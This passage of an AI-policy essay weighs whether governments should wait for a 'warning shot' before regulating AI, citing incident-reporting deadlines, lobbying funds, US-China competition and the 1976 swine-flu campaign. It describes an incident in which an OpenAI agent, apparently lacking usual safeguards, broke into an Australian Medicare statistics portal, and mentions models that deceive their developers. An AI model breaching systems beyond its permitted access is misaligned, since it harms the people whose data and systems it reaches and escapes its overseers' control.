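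The breach could not have influenced anyone until OpenAI disclosed it. The company's security team had documented it by August 12 but didn't email the Australian agency until September 10. The message went to an inbox that staff checked once a day, and it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Counted from August 12, a 15-day deadline like California's would have required OpenAI to report by August 27, and a 72-hour deadline like New York's by August 15.

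But those laws wouldn't necessarily have applied to the breach, even if it had happened in California. SB 53 counts losing control of a model as a reportable incident only if someone dies or is injured, though it also covers some models that deceive their developers. Lawmakers who want early warnings from real incidents would need a lower threshold, which would also produce many trivial reports.

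### Whether to wait for a warning shot

People who work on AI safety often call a smaller disaster that prompts action a "warning shot". Some expect governments to do little until one occurs, and Australia's example supports this view. After an incident, legislators have a specific failure to fix and don't have to rely on a scientist's estimate of its probability. The September 11 attacks likewise changed aviation security around the world. A campaigner with little money might therefore achieve more by drafting a bill and waiting for an incident than by trying to alarm a public that has other worries.

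Waiting for an AI incident before regulating works only if the incident is serious enough to frighten governments, small enough to recover from and early enough to leave them time to act. If there were a 60% chance of such an incident before any catastrophe, and a 50% chance that governments would respond to it with effective rules, waiting would succeed only 30% of the time.

The 50% may be too high, because people can explain an incident away. OpenAI said that the Medicare breach was unintentional and compromised no private information. The agent also lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, so a sceptic can say that the breach is weak evidence about the products people use. Richard Marles, the defence minister, said the review showed that Australia's cybersecurity agencies were among the best in the world. All of this may be true, and someone who relied on it could reasonably decide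 that little needed to change. An agent that breaks into a statistics portal is also far less dangerous than one that threatens humanity, so a campaigner could just as easily overstate what the breach shows.

Governments may also learn the wrong lesson. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, the United States put far more money into science, education and missiles instead of slowing the arms race. If a Chinese AI system carried out a serious attack, American officials might well respond by building their own systems faster. Or they might address only the kind of attack they had just seen, with rules on hacking that did not cover other dangers.

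It makes sense to prepare for a warning shot, but not to rely on one. After the Exxon Valdez spill, Congress could act fairly quickly because its members had been arguing about oil spill bills for years. Warnings given before an incident can help in the same way if they come with a specific proposal. When Australian officials learned of the breach, they could return to their abandoned proposal for guardrails.

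### Lobbying, China and the fear of overreacting

AI companies and their investors have a lot to lose from strict rules. Trippenbach and colleagues point to the cryptocurrency industry, which spent heavily and successfully on American elections, and to new political funds that aim to elect legislators opposed to AI regulation. One fund, Leading the Future, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It soon announced plans to campaign against Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York legislature. The legislature's version set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation, ten times the maximum in the final law.

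Companies sometimes support regulation, as Anthropic publicly did with SB 53. But even a company that supports regulation can have too much influence if officials depend on it for information. In Australia, the government learned of the Medicare breach from the company responsible for it. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes a "policy monopoly", in which the same people control how an issue is defined and who gets a say in it. Policy can then stay the same for a long time even when the issue is on the agenda.

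Competition between countries weakens warnings in a different way. An official may believe that advanced AI is dangerous and still support building it quickly because she thinks it would be worse if China built it first. The Trump administration called its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. Smaller countries worry more about investment. IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap* reports that Australia's Productivity Commission had advised regulating AI only as a last resort, to avoid falling behind economically, and that the European Union was considering a delay to parts of its own AI Act. The Montreal Protocol dealt with a similar problem by restricting trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so that no country could profit much by refusing to join, but nothing comparable exists for AI.

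Officials also fear taking drastic measures against a danger that never arrives. In 1976, after a soldier in New Jersey died of swine flu, President Gerald Ford announced a campaign to vaccinate every American. The epidemic never came. About 45 million people received the vaccine, and several hundred of them developed a paralysing illness called Guillain-Barré syndrome. Under the cost-loss rule, the campaign may still have been reasonable. But people remembered it as a fiasco, and the head of the Centers for Disease Control lost his job.

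An official who restricts AI takes a similar risk. Companies can point to lost jobs and delayed medicines if she turns out to be wrong, and few voters will thank her for preventing a disaster they never saw. This may be why governments have begun with declarations and reporting rules, which do little harm if the warnings are wrong, and have not passed bills to ban or pause advanced AI.
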